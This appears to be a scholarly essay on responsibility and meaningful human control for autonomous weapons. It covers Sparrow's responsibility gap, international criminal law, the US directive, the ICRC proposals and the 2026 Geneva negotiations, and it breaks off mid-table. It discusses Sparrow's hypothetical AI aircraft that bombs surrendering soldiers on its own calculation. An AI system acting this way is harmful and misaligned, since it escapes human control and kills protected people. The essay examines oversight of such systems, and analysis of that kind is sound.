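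People are often responsible for what they do even without a guarantee of how it will turn out. A gunner can't say exactly where each shell will land, and a motorist who drives at night without lights can't say whom he will hit, but both know enough about the risk to be responsible for taking it. Testing might show that the software makes three errors in every 100 identifications. Matthias dismisses figures like this because they do not guarantee that the machine will work on a given occasion, but the gunner and the motorist have no such guarantee either.

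Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who use opaque systems to dog handlers. A handler can't predict everything a dog will do but is still responsible for how it behaves. The comparison works best for a soldier who has trained with one system for months. But a handler can usually call the dog back and knows it will behave much the same the next day, whereas a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight.

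### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using certain weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, but Sparrow doubts that a court could fairly try anyone for what the aircraft did. His argument runs as follows:

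1. A way of fighting is acceptable only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because the weapon makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the weapon but do not determine what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that might act on beliefs and values of their own, not weapons like the Phalanx, and he doesn't claim that any such machines exist yet. He thinks existing weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no questions that other long-range weapons don't already raise. Groups such as Human Rights Watch have since taken the argument into public debate, where people apply it to much simpler weapons.

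### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow says that if nobody takes responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, we treat them like vermin. He adds that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that we should judge these weapons as we judge other engineered systems. An engineer must make a bridge strong enough, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because one of them failed, that person is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller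 call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

A single failure sometimes can't show whether a product is reliable enough. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable if no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinates. We can't tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug meets that standard. The company may owe the patient compensation, but it isn't necessarily to blame. Similarly, a standard for robots might allow attacks on one civilian for every 100 combatants. If regulators, engineers and commanders had all done their jobs, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

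Simpson and Müller set two conditions for such a standard. The robots must expose enemy civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Someone might object that the army with robots has made its own soldiers safe while enemy civilians remain in danger. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, for 40 expected deaths. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11 but raise the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. They reject it because it would make everyone else safer by putting that million in more danger. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving ten expected deaths. People would benefit unequally, but nobody would be worse off, and Simpson and Müller think robots that met their conditions would have the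 same effect.

The comparison holds only if the war stays the same. If a government that risks no soldiers starts more wars or attacks more targets, civilians could be in greater danger even though each attack is safer. Simpson and Müller also leave open whether robots would be safer than soldiers. Their example of the drug company still shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. The premise is too strict if "answer for" means "take the blame for", because even careful people sometimes cause deaths. But "answer for" could also mean giving an account and making amends, which someone may be able to do without being to blame.

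### Whether the machine's decision is really its makers'

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they have warned that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, whoever uses it anyway accepts that risk. If the weapon learns for itself, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Michael Robillard replies in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that Sparrow's argument depends on the incoherent idea of a weapon that genuinely makes decisions but is not responsible for them. In his view, people have already made what looks like the machine's decision, and the machine carries it out. A post based on his paper concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us" (Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, 2017).

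Sparrow answers the charge of incoherence by comparing sophisticated machines to child soldiers, who make decisions but whom we do not hold fully responsible. He expects such machines to be too independent to count as mere tools, but without enough understanding to deserve blame.

Simpson and Müller accept that someone can be in this position but deny that it excuses the people who send them to fight. They contrast two cases in which children killed. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger in England. A court convicted both, but Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. In the other case, Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, and his adult lieutenants abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks. Those adults are responsible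 for the children's killings, and by the same reasoning so is anyone who arms a machine that is unfit to fight.

Robillard's claim is almost literally true of the Phalanx, which fires at objects whose speed falls within a range that people set. It is less true of software trained on a million pictures, which might mistake a stretcher for a rocket launcher even though none of its makers decided that it should. But somebody decided that the software was ready for use, and can be held responsible for that decision.

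That person may be hard to find. Robillard himself, in the opinion piece *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, describes these machines as expressions of "complex institutional arrangements of humans". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign as systems become more complex. But someone may still be at fault even if investigators cannot identify them. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defence college, argues that AI could even help investigators, because it can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such a record could show that a warning appeared on a commander's screen, but not whether the commander understood it.

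### Whether commanders have enough control

Sparrow concedes that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the commander accepted that risk. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for its choices.

Himmelreich replies that commanders have a kind of control that matters. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur in any of them without that order. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a truck. The commander controlled whether the aircraft put anyone in the region at risk, but not whether it bombed that particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances the same order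 might have led it to bomb another truck, or nothing.

Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. He does not control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him. People with good intentions can be responsible for risks too. If the head of a mountain-rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a rescuer die, she may have made the right decision but must still explain it.

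On this account, the commander controls roughly whether to use the weapon at all, which Sparrow would not deny. He and Himmelreich disagree about whether controlling a risk makes someone responsible for the harm that results. Himmelreich is persuasive about answerability, but blame usually also depends on what the commander knew, which he mostly sets aside. If the aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers after thorough testing had given the commander no reason to expect it, she would owe their families an explanation, but a court that jailed her for murder would be punishing her for bad luck.

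### Whether anyone could punish the machine

Sparrow considers fining, imprisoning or destroying a robot, and concludes that none of these would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. But we would then have to care about its death as we do about a human soldier's, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the idea that robots can't be suitable subjects of punishment. Even if it is right about future machines, a Phalanx can't suffer or understand why someone is taking it apart.

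### What a war crimes court would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, unless another rule applies, people are guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If a commander activates a weapon near a village and it attacks the villagers, the commander's guilt depends largely on what the commander intended and knew.

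| The commander's state of mind | Usual legal name | Does it meet Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the weapon to attack civilians | Direct intent | Yes |
| Did not want this but was practically certain it would happen | Indirect intent | Yes |
| Knew there was a serious risk and took it | Recklessness, or *dolus eventualis* if the commander also accepted the result | Probably not, though lawyers disagree |
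| Should have known of the risk but did not | Negligence | No |

A separate rule covers commanders who attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Such an attack is a war crime only if they know the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

Judges have disagreed about whether knowingly risking a crime is enough for guilt. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a panel of the International Criminal Court held that Article 30 could cover someone who foresaw a crime as possible and accepted that it might happen. Another panel rejected this in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case in 2009, and later rulings have required the person to foresee the crime as close to certain. But in 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held that "wilful" attacks on civilians, a crime under an older treaty, include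 reckless ones.

Many users of autonomous weapons will know only that the weapon might attack civilians. In 2021, the lawyer Marta Bo argued that whether this leaves a gap in criminal responsibility depends heavily on whether the crime of attacking civilians covers people who knowingly take that risk.

The answer might also depend on whether a court considers attacks separately or together. Suppose a weapon has a one in ten chance of hitting a civilian each time it attacks. A commander who uses it once probably expects no civilian to die. If the errors are independent, a commander who uses it 50 times can be more than 99 per cent sure that it will hit at least one civilian, but can't be sure that any particular attack will. A court would find only recklessness if it considered each attack separately, but might find that the commander knew a civilian would be hit if it considered all 50 together.

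Military commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. This rule fits autonomous weapons badly, because a weapon can't commit a crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a survey of other possibilities by the legal scholar Neha Jain. Prosecutors could also look beyond the commander. Rethinking SLIC, a website on international criminal law, points out that people control these weapons at several stages, including programming and testing. A programmer who secretly trained a weapon to attack civilians would be guiltier than a commander who switched it on without knowing about the training.

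Someone who knowingly takes a large and needless risk with civilians' lives is clearly morally to blame, even if the law does not hold them responsible. Governments could agree to make this a war crime.

### Blaming the nearest person

People may also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure and protect the people who designed it.

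In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but engineers and managers had also helped cause the failure, and she was the only person a court punished for it.

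A rule that a human must approve every shot could ensure that there is always someone to blame without giving that person any real control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to question the computer's classification of the plane as a missile. If a court had jailed them, it would have punished people who had little chance of discovering the error. Sparrow raises a similar doubt about blaming a fighter pilot whose display marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

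But operators and officers who take the blame often deserve some of it. The Stark's officers had minutes to take the gun off standby, and its captain shifted responsibility from people to machines when he blamed faulty equipment.

Armed forces could decide in advance who will answer for a weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a robot does. This seems fairer than blaming the nearest operator afterwards, because the person has volunteered and may have the power to keep a doubtful weapon out of use. It could work well when an apology or a resignation is called for. But accepting responsibility can't make someone guilty of a crime, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's sentence for theft doesn't become a thief.

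### Operators who blame themselves

Moral injury is damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Scharre has suggested that fewer soldiers would suffer it if autonomous weapons did the killing. Alexander (2025) argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that operators might instead feel responsible for what the weapons did.

Alexander, an American naval officer, gives the example of a company commander who did not control a marine at the moment he broke the laws of war, but who may still feel the moral weight of the crime. He also cites research on soldiers who treat the robots they work with as if they were human, and borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that a person and a tool become a single "collective" when they pursue a goal together. He calls the result "enmeshment", and thinks it could make an operator feel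 guilty for a machine's unlawful killing.

This is a theory, and Alexander acknowledges that there has been little research on how these weapons affect the people who use them. The military cadets in Salatino's experiment said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, which is some evidence against him. But the experiment was a simulation, and guilt about a real death can develop over years.

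The commander example is more convincing than Latour's idea because it explains the guilt without making the machine part of the agent. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell him he was not to blame, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Likewise, an operator's guilt may be understandable, even admirable, without showing that the operator did wrong.

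The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term "moral injury" according to Alexander, defines it as a betrayal of what is right by someone in authority. By that definition, operators could suffer moral injury without feeling guilty, for example if their superiors gave them a weapon known to be unreliable and then blamed them when it killed the wrong people.

### The officer on the Iwo Jima

In 1989, the El Paso's Phalanx gun fired at the wreck of a drone it had already hit, and its shells killed an officer on another ship, the Iwo Jima. Many things were causally responsible for his death, including the gun, the designers' test for whether a target was still a threat, the crew's decision to ready the gun, the positions of the ships and the path of the falling drone.

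Moral responsibility depends on who could have foreseen the danger and prevented it. The people who planned the exercise could have foreseen the danger even if nobody expected the gun to fire at a wreck. They must have known that shells that miss a low target carry on past it, so a ship in the line of fire would have been in danger even from the first burst. They were answerable for the officer's death. Whether they were also to blame depends on what distance they had ordered the ships to keep and whether the crews kept it. The sailor who readied the gun as ordered probably deserved no blame.

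Simpson and Müller's defence of rare failures does little to excuse the planners, because even a small risk to the Iwo Jima is hard to justify when the El Paso could have waited for the other ship to move.

The death was not a war crime, because it happened in peacetime and the gun's crew and the victim served in the same navy. American military law does punish people who kill through serious carelessness. But a prosecutor would have had to prove that a particular person was careless, which is hard if several people each relied on someone else to keep the line of fire clear.

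Both ships were American, so no other state had a claim against the United States. The officer's family probably could not have sued the government either, because the US Supreme Court ruled in Feres v. United States (1950) that the government is not liable for injuries arising from military service. If the shells had hit a foreign merchant ship, its government could have demanded reparation without proving that any American had committed a crime.

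### Whether a gap in responsibility is a gap in agency

A person may have killed someone even if nobody is responsible for the death, because being responsible takes more than having acted. The lack of a responsible person therefore does not show that the machine acted instead. A child soldier shoots on purpose, but we may not blame him. An officer might switch on a gun that then destroys a friendly aircraft nobody could have expected to be there. The officer may not be to blame, but the crew still died because of something the officer did on purpose.

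People can also be responsible for a death that nobody decided to cause. No one on the El Paso appears to have decided to fire the second burst, but whoever failed to keep the line of fire clear may still be to blame for what it did. Finding someone to blame therefore doesn't show that anyone decided to fire, and a court could convict an operator who had no real chance to decide.

Sparrow supposes that the aircraft in his example really chooses whom to bomb. Responsibility does then seem to disappear because a machine has taken over the decision, but it would be circular to cite that gap as evidence that the aircraft chooses. A Phalanx makes no such choice between the officer's decision to activate it and the death that results. If nobody is to blame for that death, it is more likely because people took proper care, or could not have known of the danger, than because no human acted.

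## What human control over a weapon requires

Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons argue about how much control people must keep over the use of force, and have mostly left questions of agency and blame to philosophers and courts. Since 2013, campaigners and many diplomats have called the right amount "meaningful human control". Almost everyone agrees that people should have some control, but they disagree about what control consists of and whether an officer who switches a gun to automatic still has enough of it.

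### Why control had to be "meaningful"

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. The group later explained that it started from two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case.

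The group did not insist on that word. It suggested that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" might also work, since any of them would push governments to say how much control they thought was enough. In 2016, Moyes proposed that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its user should have accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result. He also proposed that someone should exercise timely judgement and be able to intervene, and that someone should be accountable for what happens.

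The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Also in 2013, its members agreed to hold expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was useful in the talks because states with very different arsenals could each assume that their own practice met the standard. The vagueness also meant that states committed to very little by supporting the phrase.

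### Informed decisions about using a weapon

Horowitz and Scharre tried to make the phrase more exact in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They name three requirements:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
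3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

These decisions are about using a weapon, so a person need not make a separate one for each thing it hits. An officer who knows what is likely to fly past the ship and how the gun will react can meet all three requirements by switching the gun to automatic. The person who presses "fire" whenever the computer prompts them fails the first requirement, because their decision is conscious but uninformed.

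The third requirement covers failures that began long before anyone operated the weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 already had poor control when they had to decide whether to fire, because of how others had designed the system and trained them.

The account is less helpful on how much information is enough. It leaves that question to the law, and lawyers disagree about what the law requires of someone who activates a weapon hours before it fires.

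### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control what they do if the process that produces their action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole system of people and machines, rather than starting with the operator, and set two conditions for human control.

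One proposed condition for human control is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is whether the weapon would have behaved differently if those people had had good reason to want it to.

The other is tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

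Neither condition requires anyone to be near a trigger. A drone that breaks off its attack when a crowd walks into view might satisfy the tracking condition better than a frightened soldier who shoots anyway. The El Paso's crew had good reason to want the Phalanx to stop before its second burst, but the gun fired it anyway, so it failed to track their reasons. It would still have failed if an officer had been watching with a hand on the override but no time to use it.

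The tracking condition has to specify moral reasons, because a weapon could respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who wanted to kill villagers. But if only good reasons count, an obedient weapon might oddly count as "out of control" simply because its user is wicked. Santoni de Sio later worked with Giulio Mecacci on the related problem that people's reasons can be nearer to or further from an action, much as their intentions can be proximal or distal. An automatic gun may track a navy's policy and a captain's plan, but there may be no operator's intention for it to track.

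The tracing condition is hard to meet when different people hold the relevant knowledge. An engineer might understand the recognition software while a commander understands the village, and neither may be able to foresee what the software will do there. If the condition requires one person to understand both, it is stricter than it looks.

### Control through the whole targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that many people in this debate overlook the control humans exercise before a weapon is launched. When an air force attacks a planned target with a guided bomb, she explains, other people have set the aim of the operation, chosen and checked the target, estimated the harm to civilians and picked the weapon before the pilot takes off. The pilot may be above cloud and never see the target.

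Ekelhof thinks the air force's control over the bomb lies in the whole process, where many people each exercise part of it. Someone who looked only in the cockpit might miss this and conclude that the air force had little control. She would therefore judge an autonomous weapon by the process around it as well as by what its operator can see or do at the end.

Ekelhof's account fits how armed forces work much better than the idea of a single soldier pulling a trigger. It shows where to look for human control, but not how much is required. The strike on the school in Minab also went through a process, which apparently failed at every stage.

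People can't always check a target in advance when a weapon searches for its own targets. If nobody knows which truck a drone will hit, the planners can't check that truck beforehand. They can only limit where the drone flies, for how long, and what it may attack.

### Whether these standards ask too much of new weapons

An artillery crew cannot see the people it is firing at or call back a shell. In the Second World War, by a widely cited American estimate, bomber crews had to drop about 9,000 bombs to be reasonably sure of hitting one building. If control requires seeing the target and being able to stop the attack until the last moment, artillery and bomber crews had very little of it. It would then be strange to forbid, for lack of control, a drone that hits the right truck nine times in ten while allowing bombs that mostly missed.

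One reply is that a crude weapon's inaccuracy has known limits. A gunner who knows how widely the shells scatter can predict roughly where and when they will land, and can check that area first. A drone that searches for two hours might strike anywhere in a large area at any point in that time, so its user has more to foresee, even though the drone may be more accurate than the shells.

Someone could also admit the inconsistency and apply stricter rules to old weapons. About 160 states have done this by joining a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although five European countries that fear Russia have recently left it.

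A standard could also vary with the weapon. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey distinguishes five levels of human control, from most to least. At the first, a person deliberates about a target before any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth nobody is involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require one of the first two levels. They would accept the fourth only for purely defensive weapons used against objects, such as a Phalanx firing at missiles.

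This answers the objection better than a single standard does, but it still depends on whether the labels describe what really happens, since a person at the second level might choose from the program's list in 20 seconds.

### Extending the standards to software that recommends targets

Campaigners devised "meaningful human control" for weapons that fire by themselves, but the problem always included people pressing a button without understanding. Several proposals now apply similar standards to decision support, including Davidovic's requirement that human judgement be a key part of why a target was hit. Tracking and tracing are easy to apply there too, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant them for self-driving cars as well as weapons.

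Another approach uses existing law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British group takes its name, obliges states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska has argued that this duty should cover decision-support systems that influence attacks, even though they are not weapons. Reviewers of Maven, for example, might have asked whether its users would expect it to flag old intelligence.

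More than 50 states have also endorsed a 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI, which covers decision support. The declaration calls on states to train people to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias, but it isn't binding.

Deciding which planning tools should need legal review is difficult. Commanders use weather forecasts and road maps to plan attacks, and few people would want a legal review of each. A rule could reasonably cover programs that name a target or estimate how many civilians will die, since officers are tempted to adopt such answers as their own.

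### The American directive

The United States has preferred the term "judgment" to "control". Since 2012, the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that no fixed level is appropriate in every situation. In their view, judgment means that humans are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require them to control it manually.

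On this reading, an officer can exercise all the required judgement by deciding to activate a weapon. That is a respectable position, but how much judgement is required depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate", which the department decides for itself.

The January 2023 version puts more weight on procedure. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator before continuing.

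The senior review is not required for supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel" targets. The Phalanx in automatic mode is the obvious example. The gun's makers and users must still test it, train its operators and have lawyers review it. The word "materiel" rules out people as targets, but it presumably allows the gun to fire at a piloted aircraft.

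The 2023 version adds an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Automatic fire may save hundreds of people on a crewed ship, but on an empty one it saves only equipment, which is a much weaker reason to risk killing a friendly pilot.

The directive does not prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon. A drone that found and attacked soldiers on its own would need senior approval, but the deputy secretary of defense could waive that requirement if the military need were urgent.

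### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants binding limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes wording for two of these limits.

One ICRC proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person and any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", words that closely follow the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. Unlike the argument from dignity, these reasons depend on what the weapons are likely to do, so better technology could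 in principle weaken some of them.

The other proposal would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The law also lets soldiers attack civilian objects that the enemy is using. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon trained to recognise that bus might hit it after it had stopped carrying troops, whereas a tank remains a military objective.

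Under these two rules, the Phalanx could still fire automatically at missiles and warplanes, but perhaps not at small boats, since a speedboat packed with explosives is a military objective only because of its use. The restriction would also have ruled out sending a drone to choose among propane tanks at an ordinary petrol station, as Russian operators apparently did in Zaporizhzhia.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, shows that the ICRC does not think existing law always requires direct control over a weapon, but its delegate said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. This requirement is still demanding, because someone who cannot say what might trigger a weapon in the next six hours cannot control its effects.

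### The definition agreed in Geneva

After three years of work, a group of government experts officially adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. The treaty's 128 members reached consensus on the text, but it is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers any set of weapons and other technology that, working together, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, without a human operator intervening.

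The definition makes an exception when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The quoted phrase means much the same as it does in the American directive. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the phrase does not cover a class of targets from which the system selects what to engage.

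In another United Nations transcript from that week, Norway had said that people do not form such a group just by being enemy soldiers. The exception therefore draws much the same line as the distinction between intending to hit a particular target and intending to hit whatever fits a description. Philosophers can accept that both kinds of attack may be intentional killings and still see why diplomats would want rules mainly for the second.

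Some delegations also wanted the exception to apply only if people had determined the moment or the circumstances of the attack. China objected that weapons that wait passively to be triggered have existed since the First World War, and that many non-autonomous weapons would then count as autonomous. Israel argued that a human has already made the critical judgement once someone has chosen the target. Singapore pointed out that people can only anticipate the circumstances of a future attack, not determine them.

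Israel's argument is strongest when little time passes between the choice of target and the attack. If a weapon waits a week for one named warship, a person has chosen the target, but the ship may have surrendered by the time it arrives.

The word "capable" causes a different problem. The Chair said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its purpose. A Phalanx in manual mode can fire by itself as soon as someone changes the setting, so it seems to meet the definition even while it waits for the operator's consent. One could answer that the exception applies, because consenting to fire at a particular track determines a specific target. Either way, a definition based on capability is a poor guide to whether a human decided on a given shot.

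Sari finds the definition broad in another respect. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that the weapon needed them to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software that might contribute to an attack could count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review them as weapons. He doubts that this was clearly intended. If governments read the text this way, the rules could cover some decision-support software, but only where it operates together with a weapon that can select and engage targets without further help.

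### "Control and human judgment"

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The version that states adopted nine months later has "control and human judgment". Delegates argued at length over the new order because "human" might now apply only to "judgment".

According to the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. It said people could exercise judgement through design, settings, mission planning and activation. Britain thought human mechanisms were only part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan answered that "control" by itself might suggest a machine could control itself, whereas people limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off.

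A disagreement about when people must have control mattered more. A draft the Chair put on screen let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Ireland proposed adding that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. It also thought the proposal contradicted the idea of autonomy.

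Norway said that if the law requires a new judgement because circumstances have changed, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon. It did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant control. One decision beforehand may be all the law can require for a missile that arrives in nine seconds, but the law may require more for a drone that searches for an hour.

Pakistan identified the central issue, the difference between acting carefully and being able to act. A commander might check everything conscientiously, activate a weapon that nobody can recall, and then watch a school bus drive into the area. The commander would satisfy a rule that requires only care, but not one that requires the ability to act, because they can no longer do anything to stop the attack.

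The compromise leans towards flexibility. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, records Italy saying that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly" under the agreed text. An officer's decision to activate a gun could therefore count as control, if the decision was good enough to keep the attack lawful.

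### What the negotiators took out

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The changes removed references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. The text now refers only to humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole, which could matter if police used such a weapon outside a war.

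The negotiators also removed the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". Ukraine had called the demand for predictable and reliable weapons "ordinary common sense", according to a United Nations transcript, while other states worried that the terms had no settled legal meaning. Removing them may matter less than it appears to, because the Chair's summary of the adopted text mentions a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is close to what Horowitz and Scharre ask for, but an army could more easily claim to have met it than a requirement to show that the weapon is reliable.

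Other provisions had been dropped earlier. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, and it included a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law. The Chair announced on 3 September that he had removed that paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had.

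The December draft also listed the number of engagements among the things that people should limit. By the final week, the version under discussion no longer included this limit, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway argued that a weapon is more likely to keep acting as its commander intended if it must get fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks. A limit of one attack could have given the El Paso's crew a chance to stop before the second burst.

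### How governments read the result

Governments began to interpret the text before adopting it. Turkey said that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also said the text should not lead to a binding treaty. Russia repeated afterwards that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

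The United States praised the paragraphs on control and judgment as a major advance. Its tone had been less favourable in May 2025, when it argued that humanitarian law does not require human control (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The two positions are consistent if control is only one way of complying with the law and not a duty in itself.

Austria, Panama and France had all joined the consensus. Austria nevertheless called the outcome well below its expectations, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters. The agreed text allows an officer's earlier decision to count as control without saying when that decision is too early or too uninformed to count.

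### Two more years

The treaty's members met again in November 2026 for a review conference. By September, 76 states had supported negotiating a binding agreement, including 70 of the treaty's members, a majority. But the conference decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support.

Anews reports that the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

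### Four cases

The table applies these accounts and policies to four cases. The Phalanx is defending a crewed ship at sea. The hurried approvals are like those Israeli officers described to Abraham, in which someone spends about 20 seconds confirming that a target is male. The drone searches part of a front line for soldiers and vehicles, and nobody can recall it.

| | Phalanx, automatic mode | Phalanx, manual mode | Hurried approval of software's targets | Attack drone over an area |
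|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre: informed, conscious decisions | Met, if the officer knows what may fly past | Met on the same condition | Not met; the decision is uninformed | Met only if the commander knows who is in the area |
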